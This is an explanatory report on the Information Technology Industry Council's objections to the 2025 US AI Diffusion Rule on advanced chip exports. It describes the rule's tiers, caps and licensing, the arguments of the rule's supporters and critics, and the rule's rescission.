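# The Information Technology Industry Council's Opposition to the AI Diffusion Rule

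## ITI and the rule it opposed

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a Washington trade association that represents technology companies before governments. It opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, and would have capped sales to most countries. ITI objected to the caps, the division of countries into tiers and the way the department issued the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and formally removed it in November 2026.

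### ITI and its members

In June 2026, ITI senior vice president Mike Flynn told the Senate Banking Committee that the association represented 80 companies, including chip designers and manufacturers, leading AI laboratories, cloud providers and application developers (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) lists Nvidia, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI as members, and Curi's *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026) adds Google. These companies have different interests in chip exports. Nvidia sells the chips, Amazon and Google use them in data centres and rent out the computing power, and OpenAI needs them to train and run its models.

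ITI presents its positions as the consensus of this membership, but it will take a position over the objection of a prominent member. The clearest example is from September 2026, after the count of 80, when ITI wrote to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees asking them to strip three export-control bills from the annual defence bill. The AI company Anthropic supported all three and quit the association. An ITI spokesperson told Curi that the letter reflected the "broad consensus position of the ITI membership", but did not explain how ITI establishes a consensus or whether members vote. An ITI letter is therefore decent evidence of where most members stood but weak evidence of any one company's view.

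Jason Oxman has led ITI since early 2019. He came from the Electronic Transactions Association, which represents the payments industry, and succeeded Dean Garfield, who had run ITI for nine years, according to Nextgov's *Tech Industry Group Names New Leader* (2019). Oxman was still president and chief executive in early 2026, when he promoted ITI's February policy conference in its release *ITI’s The Intersect Tech Policy Summit Happening in Washington D.C*. The release gives 1916 as the year ITI was founded. Oxman also sits on the board of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), according to Nasscom's conference biography *Jason Oxman*. ITIF is a think tank separate from ITI, and its publications are not ITI statements.

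### How the rule controlled chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, had restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022. The agency revised those controls four times by December 2024 and aimed them mainly at China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie.

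The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), issued that January, required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any destination, ship them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country. BIS applied the same requirement to chips that foreign factories make with certain US technology or software. The rest of the rule set out who was exempt and how officials would treat applications from everyone else.

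That treatment depended on a country's tier. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and some two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would presumptively deny applications for these destinations. Every other country fell into the middle tier, which put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen.

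Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that BIS chose the allies because they had measures against diversion (the passing on of exported chips to a barred buyer or country) and shared US security interests. BIS put Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal in the middle tier even though they belong to NATO. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggests that BIS also applied an unofficial test of whether a country's own export controls and enforcement were as strict as those of the US.

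BIS determined a buyer's tier by where the buyer was located and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters, so a Chinese company's data centre in Germany would have faced the same presumption of denial as one in China.

BIS gave every middle-tier country the same default cap, whatever its population or the size of its data-centre industry. The cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of chip computing power, for the whole of 2025 to 2027. Officials would apply a presumption of approval to licence applications until the licensed total reached the cap, and would refuse them after that. Chips exported before 2025 did not count. A government could have its cap raised by up to 100% by giving Washington security assurances.

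Several exceptions removed the need for a licence altogether:

- Buyers located in an allied country, with a parent company also based in one, could receive unlimited quantities. They first had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies outside the allied group, or rent them to such companies for training the most powerful models.
- A buyer anywhere outside the bottom tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year. These small orders did not count against the country cap. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so that a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.
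- Private companies outside the bottom tier could receive chips in order to develop, manufacture or store them, which kept the supply chain moving.

### Validated end users

A company that wanted to build large data centres in the middle tier could also apply to become a validated end user, an operator that BIS approves in advance and that then needs no licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this programme to data centres in October 2024, and the new rule split it in two.

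"Universal" status was for companies with headquarters in the United States or an allied country. One approval let them build anywhere outside the bottom tier, but they could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

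Companies from any country outside the bottom tier could apply for "National" status, but each approval covered only one country. Each approved company's allowance in that country rose in steps from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027.

Both kinds of approval came with strict conditions. The operator had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding federal security standard for cloud services, report twice a year on where its chips were, and show that it did not depend on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips or networking equipment. BIS also prohibited windows in the server core.

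In return, the operator's chips stopped counting against the country cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* illustrates this with an imaginary "company ABC". While ABC lacks approved status, each licence it receives uses part of the host country's cap. Once ABC has national status, it draws on its own allowance, leaving the rest of the country's cap for other buyers.

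### What the limits meant in chips

TPP is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it. A chip's TPP is twice the number of trillions of multiply-and-add operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A shipment's TPP is the sum over its chips. CSIS equates the default cap with 49,901 of Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI work at the time, which implies about 15,830 TPP for each one:

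790,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 49,900 chips

The same division gives the other limits.

| Limit | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Default country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with full government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, in 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

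An American cloud company with universal status that owned the equivalent of one million H100s worldwide could place up to 250,000 of them in the middle tier under the 25% limit. Under the 7% limit, it could place no more than 70,000 in any one middle-tier country, so it would need at least four countries to use its full 250,000. It would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

This one company could install 70,000 chips in India, for example, which is more than the default cap for all buyers there without approved status combined. A cloud company with 100,000 chips could place only 7,000 there. A company would need about 713,000 chips worldwide for its 7% limit to equal the default country cap. Universal status was therefore worth far more to the largest cloud companies than to smaller ones, though a smaller company could apply for national status instead.

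A cap fixed in TPP would have allowed fewer chips as each chip got faster. CSIS calculated that 790 million TPP equals about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, or about 13,200 of its GB300s. The percentage limits would not have tightened in this way, because they grew with the company's fleet.

It is less clear how tightly the percentages would have constrained companies. CSIS cites industry data showing that more than half of AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and more than three quarters was in the top tier overall, which suggests that the industry as a whole was within the limits. Individual companies could still have exceeded them. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS expected would take it past 7% in that country.

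### The control on closed model weights

The rule dealt mainly with chips, but it also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines. For the first time, BIS required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights. The requirement affected no existing model, because the threshold was 10^26 computational operations in training, roughly double what the most advanced models of the day had taken, according to Perkins Coie.

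By default, BIS would refuse these weights to any company headquartered outside the top tier. American and allied companies could move them without a licence to secure facilities anywhere outside the bottom tier. Validated end users also needed specific permission to train a model of this size outside the top tier, but they could still let middle-tier customers use such a model remotely.

The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best open model, even if the closed model's training had exceeded 10^26 operations. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

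### Why the government chose this design

Officials gave reasons both for restricting AI and for spreading it. The preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), relied on two federal assessments from 2024. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had warned that AI could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. The Department of Homeland Security had reached a similar view on chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

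The administration also wanted other countries to build on American technology. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the aim as making sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". It presented the exception for small orders as an improvement on existing practice because most chip orders, including those from universities and hospitals, would fall under it. The exception was an improvement for buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, where, as CSIS points out, any purchase of these chips had already needed a licence. But other middle-tier countries had faced no restriction before and now had a cap.

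Concerns about smuggling and about where the most powerful models would be built also help explain why BIS limited quantities in countries it did not regard as adversaries. Chips were reaching China through third countries, and CSIS reads the caps as an admission that the United States could not police every data centre abroad, so it was safer to have fewer surplus chips in circulation. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. CSIS describes the same goal more bluntly, as keeping the middle tier at least a generation behind.

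### An interim final rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public comments on it. Agencies usually start with a proposed rule, which has no legal force during the comment period. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, the day of its release, and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 15 January.

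BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, and until 15 January 2026 to meet its main security requirements for data centres. The agency explained in the preamble that it was placing new worldwide requirements on a fast-moving industry, and that companies needed time to study and comment on the rule. Some of the licence exceptions were available immediately.

Comments were also due on 15 May, the day compliance was to begin. Companies had four months to argue for changes, but BIS had left itself no time to make them by then. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) recorded 67 comments on the rule. Compliance never began, because the agency announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule and, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports, told its enforcement officials not to apply it.

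## ITI's objections to the caps, the tiers and the process

ITI signed three letters opposing the AI Diffusion Rule between 20 December 2024 and 13 January 2025, one on its own and two with different groups of trade associations.

| Date | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | ITI, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) | Jeffrey Zients, White House chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, national security advisor |
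| 7 January 2025 | ITI alone, in the name of Jason Oxman | Gina Raimondo, Secretary of Commerce |
| 13 January 2025 | ITI, SIA, the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), SEMI and the Semiconductor Technology Leadership Council | President Joe Biden |

The first two letters responded to a draft that the associations knew from reports. The five associations that wrote in December introduced their description of the caps with "As we understand it". BIS released the finished rule on 13 January, and the third letter followed later that day.

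SIIA published the December letter, and SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024) is the fullest case against the rule that carries ITI's name. But it is a coalition document, and there is no way to tell which of its arguments came from ITI. Oxman's letter to Raimondo is better evidence of ITI's own view, though no published copy has been found. Reuters obtained a copy, and Karen Freifeld's article *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access* summarised its argument that the rule would place arbitrary constraints on American companies' sales of computing systems abroad and cede the global market to competitors. Oxman also objected to "rushing a consequential and complex rule to completion" and asked the department to issue any such controls as a proposed rule.

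NFTC's letter to Biden, *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), is almost entirely about procedure. It also covers a second rule, then unpublished, on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

No ITI statement on the rule's publication has come to light, nor has any ITI comment among the 67 in the BIS docket. CCIA and TechNet, which had signed the December letter, each issued a statement. On 12 May 2025, three days before comments closed, ITI sent the White House budget office a long list of regulations to cut or change. ITI's *Response to OMB Request for Information on Deregulation* (2025) has a section on semiconductors that complains about tariffs and the paperwork for chip-factory subsidies, but it does not mention the AI Diffusion Rule. ITI may have been making its case in private, or may have thought the rule was already doomed. Its known written objections to the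 rule are mostly in the three letters.

Three documents from the rule's supporters address the same arguments, though they were not written to answer ITI specifically. The leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Raimondo on 2 January urging her to go ahead. The AI company Anthropic, which later quit ITI over chip controls, supported the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, was more lukewarm about the rule in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, and looked ahead to a "strong, streamlined successor".

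### Whether the caps would hand the market to China

The associations' main argument in December was that the caps would help Chinese suppliers. A country that had used up its cap would buy more computing power from someone else. Chinese companies would gain customers and money to improve their chips, and the US would lose sales and influence over the buyer's infrastructure. This is the only substantive argument that also appears in Freifeld's account of Oxman's letter, so it is safe to attribute it to ITI itself.

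The argument depends on whether Chinese companies had good enough chips to sell, and Anthropic argued that they did not. It calculated that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Huawei's computing per watt had improved by only 14% over its 2019 chip, while Nvidia's had improved by 167% over its 2020 chip. Anthropic also said that only 20% of Huawei's earlier 910B chips came out of production without defects, and that Chinese AI software was years behind. It acknowledged that Huawei's complete systems could match or exceed Nvidia's in raw computing power, but they needed far more electricity.

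Some of the evidence in IAPS's comment points the other way. IAPS cited reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made enough chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, for Huawei to build a million 910Cs despite sanctions. Anthropic gives the 910C's speed as 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second. This figure already counts each multiplication and addition separately, so the chip's TPP is:

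780 × 16 = 12,480

A million of them would total about 12.5 billion TPP, or nearly 16 default country caps, so in theory Huawei could have supplied a good number of middle-tier countries. But Chinese AI companies wanted these chips too. Anthropic reported that leading Chinese laboratories were stockpiling and smuggling American chips to keep up, which suggests that China had few of its own to spare for export in 2025.

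It is also unclear how many sales the American companies would have lost. Anthropic expected demand for advanced chips to exceed supply for years, and argued that in the near term there would not be enough chips and power equipment to build both in the US and overseas. If so, a chip that the rule kept from a buyer in Malaysia would have gone to one in Texas, and Nvidia would have lost little revenue. Anthropic had an interest in the rule, since it needs a great deal of computing power and would have had fewer foreign competitors for it.

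ITI's argument is stronger over the longer term, where it had independent support. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), published ten days after the rule, argued that foreign sales fund investment in the next generation of American chips. Brookings expected the roughly 150 middle-tier countries to build supply chains outside US jurisdiction, and named Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates as capable of doing so. It did not estimate how quickly they could do this or how many sales the US would lose.

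The Bureau of Industry and Security set caps for the three years up to 2027 but declined to specify any for later years. For those three years, the rule's supporters had the better evidence, because Chinese chips were scarce and American ones were selling out. But a government planning a national data-centre programme would have had to consider what Washington might allow after 2027, so ITI's warning was plausible for such a buyer.

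### Whether the limits would alienate partners

The five associations also objected to caps on countries that included "some of America's most valued trading partners". They thought governments in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East would see the caps as an attempt to hold back their technological development, and might turn to companies linked to the Chinese state. A government could resent a cap even if it never expected to reach it, so this concern is partly separate from the commercial one.

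As far as the public record shows, ITI did not criticize the tier system itself in any of the three letters. The December letter does not mention the tiers, and the letter to Biden mentions neither tiers nor caps. ITI objected to the tiers only indirectly, by opposing the harmful effects on the middle tier. It did not say that the US should treat all countries alike or that BIS had put particular countries in the wrong group. Some ITI members may have been content with a system that gave the largest American cloud companies the most freedom abroad, but the letters give no reason for the omission.

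Brookings criticised the structure because a company with universal status that filled its 7% limit in just three countries would have 21% of its computing power there, using up most of its 25% allowance for the whole middle tier. Companies would therefore concentrate on large markets such as India and Brazil. Even those countries would probably not get all they wanted, and most of the others could be left with very little.

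Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi saw the same foreign demand as leverage. They argued that since partners and adversaries alike wanted American chips, the US should make access conditional on keeping a distance from China. They proposed refusing advanced chips to any country with a Chinese military base and closed model weights to any country that hosted Huawei's cloud infrastructure.

This leverage depends on buyers having no other supplier, so the disagreement again depends on the quality and supply of Chinese chips. The committee's argument also supports conditions better than it supports the caps that BIS adopted. The default cap did not depend on a country's relations with China, and even a country that did everything the US government asked could only have doubled its cap.

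The rule's supporters conceded some of these points. The leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP acknowledged that "reasonable minds can differ" on the draft's complexity, and IAPS agreed that overly broad or complex rules can strain cooperation with other countries. Anthropic suggested letting countries with strong data-centre security and export controls move between tiers and obtain more chips. It also proposed stricter requirements for countries with a high risk of smuggling, which would have to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies.

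### Whether anyone could enforce the caps

The associations argued in December that exporters could not comply with the caps in practice. To know whether a sale would take a country over its limit, an exporter would have to add up all sales to that country, including sales by foreign competitors. They called this costly and impractical.

This objection may have been fair to the draft, but the published rule did not require exporters to have their competitors' data. Only licensed chips counted against a country's cap, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could keep the count from the applications it approved. BIS set up a public dashboard of each country's cap and the amount licensed so far, which it promised to update regularly, so exporters only had to look up the figure. The percentage limits for validated end users didn't require competitors' data either, because they depended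 on the company's own chips.

The exception for small orders still had a smaller version of the problem. BIS limited how much each buyer could receive in a year, so a seller needed to know what the buyer had already bought from others. The seller could ask, but would have had trouble checking the answer.

Licensed chips are also much easier to count than to track after delivery. The supporters' own evidence partly backs the associations' doubts about enforcement. IAPS wrote that persistent enforcement failures had let smugglers take substantial quantities of restricted chips into China. Anthropic cited a case in which Singapore prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

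Another of Anthropic's examples is weaker. Anthropic described an operation that sent 53,000 banned chips to China through a South Korean company, but the chips were worth $12 million, or about $226 each. Anthropic itself valued 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, or roughly $23,500 each, so most of the 53,000 chips were not top-end AI chips.

Anthropic argued that only a worldwide licence requirement would stop smuggling, because Chinese buyers got around controls on certain countries by setting up shell companies elsewhere. But the associations thought a worldwide system would be too much to police. IAPS turned to a technical solution, location verification, which lets a supplier or regulator check where a chip is. This would address diversion more directly than a cap, which limits how many chips are available to smuggle but does not show where they went.

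The associations also complained that the requirements for getting a licence or approved status were untested and in some cases unclear. They expected American companies to delay or abandon projects abroad as a result. After the rule was published, Brookings also found the criteria for universal status unclear.

### Whether BIS had the staff

The associations' last substantive argument was that BIS lacked the resources to run a worldwide licensing and monitoring system. Their letter gave no figures for the agency's staff or the number of applications they expected, so readers can't judge from it how large the shortfall would have been.

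The licence exceptions and advance approvals would have let many routine transactions go ahead without individual review. But the agency would still have had to examine security at data centres around the world, check their operators' reports and negotiate assurances with foreign governments.

The supporters did not dispute the point. Anthropic asked for more funding and analytic and monitoring resources for BIS, arguing that export controls work only if the agency enforces them. Some of the supporters' other proposals would have given the agency more to do. Anthropic wanted BIS to lower the 1,700-chip threshold for small orders, which would have sent more of them for review, and the Select Committee's leaders wanted BIS to update the rule more often than once a year.

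This was the associations' best-supported objection. Congress could have given BIS more money, so the objection does not mean that BIS should have dropped the rule. But BIS issued the rule before it had any assurance of that funding.

### The missing proposed rule

ITI's complaint about procedure is its best-documented objection, because it appears in all three letters, including the one ITI wrote alone. The associations said BIS had neither published a proposed rule nor consulted industry, and that the administration was rushing out a complex regulation in its final days. In the letter to Biden, they called this an "unprecedented abandonment" of regulatory norms and export-control practice.

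"Unprecedented" was an exaggeration, since the same letter describes a December 2024 export-control rule that BIS had also issued as an interim final rule with immediate effect. The associations were also wrong, at least about the AI Diffusion Rule, to suggest that companies would have to comply at once, since BIS had given them until 15 May.

The associations accused agencies of not following "federal rulemaking processes", though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was within its legal powers. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments, but section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from that requirement. The associations had a better argument in the same act, which calls for export rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely", because a proposed rule would have served the first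 two aims better. BIS quoted that phrase in its preamble to explain why it was giving companies time before they had to comply.

Announcing limits in advance posed a security risk because it gave buyers time to stockpile. Anthropic reported that Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the US restricted them in 2025, and that Chinese firms were also stockpiling ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date. But BIS had itself created the four-month window between January and May. If it could accept the risk of stockpiling then, it is hard to see why the same risk ruled out a comment period of similar length.

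The complaint about consultation is harder to judge. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a law firm's analysis, describes the rule as the product of a broad interagency process, but that means discussion within the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) held a public briefing on 15 January, after releasing the rule. CCIA's narrower complaint, that there had been no formal notice and comment, is certainly true. The public record does not show whether officials also failed to speak to companies informally, as the associations' broader wording implies.

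The associations also objected that the next administration would have to deal with any mistakes in a rule it had not helped develop. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), Biden officials told reporters that they had consulted Trump's team. That weakens the objection somewhat, but the claim came from the officials under criticism, and they could have consulted the team without letting it help write the rule.

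ITI's preferred procedure would also have left the final decision to Trump. When Oxman asked for a proposed rule on 7 January, Biden had 13 days left in office, too few to publish a draft, collect comments and finish the rule. According to Data Center Dynamics, SIA asked Biden either to issue a proposed rule or to leave the policy to Trump. ITI asked only for a proposed rule.

### The "not economically significant" label

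In December the five associations said they understood that officials had designated the rule "not economically significant". They objected that the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold for a significant regulatory action, and that the correct designation would have required public participation.

The associations were confusing "significant" rules with "economically significant" ones. Under the executive orders then in force, a rule could be significant for several reasons, such as raising novel policy issues. It was economically significant if it was likely to affect the economy by $200 million or more a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's entry in the Federal Register lists the published rule as significant. The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda lists the plan to rescind it, under the same identification number, as "Other Significant", a category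 for significant rules that fall below the economic threshold. The associations had therefore probably heard correctly about the label, but it did not mean that officials considered the rule unimportant.

The size of the AI industry was the wrong measure, because the $200 million threshold applies to the rule's effect. Even so, the label is hard to believe. At Anthropic's price of about $40 million for 1,700 H100s, $200 million would buy 8,500 of them, only about a sixth of one country's default cap. The rule would have reached the threshold by preventing the sale of that many chips a year across some 150 countries. Officials could have replied that the companies would sell those chips elsewhere, reducing the net effect.

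Classifying the rule as economically significant would not have given the associations what they wanted. It would mainly have required the agency to analyse costs and benefits in more detail, and the rule would still have been exempt from prior comment. But a published estimate of the costs would have given ITI something concrete to dispute.

### Why 120 days of comment did not satisfy ITI

None of the three letters discusses the comment period that followed the rule's release, so readers have to infer ITI's view of that period from the rest of what ITI signed.

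The main difference between an interim final rule and a proposed rule is that an interim final rule stays in force if the agency does nothing after the comments come in, while a proposed rule never takes effect. By January BIS had chosen the tiers, the size of the caps and the percentage limits, and companies would have had to persuade it to reopen those decisions. The associations told Biden that such rules could rest on "faulty assumptions and incomplete data" and wanted BIS to gather the data before it settled the design.

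A company that wanted validated end user status by 15 May would also have had to start its application and security work under terms it was still arguing against. Some of the harm that the associations predicted did not depend on compliance. If foreign governments took the caps as a sign that Washington meant to hold them back, they could start looking for other suppliers as soon as BIS announced the rule, and a later amendment might not persuade them to return.

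However, the delay gave ITI much of what a proposed rule would have given it. For nearly all of the four months before compliance was due, a new administration could decide whether to keep the caps. Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes* reported that Biden's officials had acknowledged this in the week they released the rule.

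## From publication to the May 2025 rescission

The Trump administration had until 15 May 2025 to act before companies would have to comply with the rule. Several of ITI's allies openly lobbied the administration before then. ITI's own activity is harder to trace, and most of its known work in these months concerned other subjects.

### What ITI did after publication

ITI hired the lobbying firm Fierce Government Relations on 15 February, soon after the change of government, according to the firm's *Lobbying Registration* (2025). Five of the seven lobbyists on the form had worked for Republican members of Congress, including Mitch McConnell and Steve Scalise, and the other two had worked in the White House. The form lists "international trade and export controls" among their subjects, alongside tax cuts, AI and cybersecurity, but does not name the AI Diffusion Rule.

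ITI also responded to a White House request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The request closed on 15 March, and NITRD, the federal office that collected the submissions, counts 10,068 of them in *Comments Received in Response to* (2025). According to MeriTalk's *Tech Leaders Tell Trump to Keep AI Regulations Light*, ITI asked for limited regulation, federal legislation to pre-empt state AI laws, and faster government purchasing of AI. The article does not mention chips or export controls, but it covers two associations' submissions only briefly, so ITI could have raised the rule without MeriTalk reporting it.

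ITI's 12 May letter to the White House budget office did not mention the rule. At the end of the month, *ITI Responds to White House AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI* (Edwards, 2025) described ITI's recommendations on long-term research funding and AI cybersecurity, which did not mention the rule either. No ITI statement on the decision to rescind the rule has been found.

The clearest sign that ITI lobbied the new administration on the subject dates from after the rescission. *Lobbying Report* (2025), signed on 16 October, carries ITI's address, names ITI's Mike Flynn as a lobbyist and lists "AI Diffusion" among its trade issues. It appears to cover July to September. ITI's lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the Commerce Department, the White House and six other agencies on trade, but the form does not show which issues they raised with whom or what they asked for. Lobbying organisations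 report every quarter, so ITI's reports for January to June would better show whether it worked on the rule before May.

The public record therefore contains little about ITI's campaign in these months. ITI may still have been active, since associations do much of their lobbying in meetings, and disclosure forms record only the institutions they contacted.

### What the other associations asked for

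TechNet (2025), which had signed the December letter with ITI, wrote to the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 20 March. It asked him to review and improve the rule but wanted to keep much of it, including controls set by country, the exceptions for allied buyers and chip manufacturing, and the easier treatment of small orders. It wanted security standards in place of "arbitrary computing power thresholds". It also asked for agreements between governments that would let countries obtain more chips, more resources for BIS, and better monitoring of where chips went.

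TechNet repeated the December complaint about counting competitors' sales, even though the published rule left that counting to BIS. It seems to have reused the argument without checking it against the final text. Arguments that ITI had signed in December thus reached Lutnick under another association's name.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) (SIA), another signatory of the December letter, was more critical. It filed its comments with BIS on 15 April, a month before the deadline, to give the administration time to use them. SIA said the rule needed a "significant rethink" and raised several problems that do not appear in the letters ITI signed:

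- BIS had issued a separate rule days later that presumed many advanced wafers and dies, the unfinished forms of a chip, were meant for data centres. These cross several borders during manufacturing, and SIA argued that each crossing could count against a country's cap. A country with a large chip-packaging industry might then exhaust its cap without gaining any computing power.
- Some SIA members' products had become nearly four times as powerful in two years. At that rate, the small-order allowance of about 1,700 H100s would cover only about 425 chips of the newer generation.
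- Companies would have a reason to apply for licences early, and for more chips than they needed, to secure a share of the cap and keep competitors out.
- The exception for chip manufacturing did not cover repair or refurbishment, so companies would need licences for that work.

Some of these points are stronger than others. The manufacturing exception might have kept much of the wafer traffic out of the count, because only licensed shipments counted toward a cap. SIA also warned that a single large cloud company could fill a country's whole allotment, but chips for a company with validated end user status would not have counted toward it. SIA counted more than twenty NATO allies in the middle tier, but BIS's list of allied countries leaves 19. The point about hardware improving is hard to answer, because BIS had fixed the small-order limit in total processing performance (TPP), so the limit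 would cover fewer chips as each chip became more powerful.

SIA also objected to the tiers themselves. It wanted BIS to use the country groups already in its regulations, which companies knew how to apply.

DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents the European technology industry, told BIS on 9 May that it was concerned about the rule. It said that the US and the EU relied on each other's strengths.

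### Companies and Congress

Individual companies also lobbied. Google, an ITI member, asked for "balanced export controls" in its AI Action Plan submission, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* quotes Nvidia's first-quarter lobbying disclosure, in which the company cited the AI Diffusion Rule by number. The nearly $1 million also covered lobbying on other subjects, so it is an upper limit on what Nvidia spent on this rule.

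Republicans in Congress made the strongest public demands. On 30 April, Representatives Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin wrote to Lutnick asking him to withdraw the rule or fundamentally change its structure (Office of Representative McCormick, 2025). They argued that middle-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers, as many had for 5G networks, and that American chipmakers would lose the revenue that pays for new designs.

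Their letter shares some phrasing with SIA's comments from two weeks earlier. SIA had complained that the controls applied "regardless of use case or cluster size", and the representatives wrote "regardless of cluster size or use case". Both also called the products at stake "mainstream". The representatives' staff may have read SIA's filing, or both may have drawn on the same industry material. The overlap is modest evidence that the chip industry's arguments were reaching Congress, but it does not point to ITI in particular.

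Senator Pete Ricketts led a letter asking Lutnick to withdraw the rule before the compliance date. He mentioned the letter on 7 May in his office's *Ricketts Statement on Trump Administration’s Plan to Rescind Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

The public demands ranged from revising the rule, which TechNet wanted, to withdrawing it, which Ricketts wanted. SIA and the two representatives fell in between. ITI's last known request was Oxman's in January, for BIS to start with a proposed rule. The administration's eventual choice was closest to what Ricketts wanted.

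### What BIS announced

The plan was public by 7 May, when Ricketts welcomed it. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, quotes BIS calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a "much simpler rule" in its place. The full announcement followed on 13 May.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the bureau would publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and issue a replacement later. In the meantime, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, told enforcement officials not to enforce the diffusion rule.

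This left the rule in the Export Administration Regulations. BIS had added it by publishing it in the Federal Register and needed to publish another rule there to remove it. A press release could not remove it, and neither could Kessler's instruction, which changed how officials would act but not what the regulations required. He or a successor could have reversed the instruction. The title of WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) is therefore more accurate than the many headlines that called the rule rescinded.

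The older controls on chip exports to China stayed in force, and BIS published three guidance documents on the same day to reinforce them. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists them:

- A policy statement on chips used to train AI models. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), it emphasised existing "catch-all" controls, under which an exporter may need a licence for otherwise unrestricted goods if it knows they will serve certain prohibited uses.
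- Advice to companies on preventing diversion.
- A warning about advanced Chinese chips, including specific Huawei Ascend models. It relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids companies to deal in goods when they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules in connection with them.

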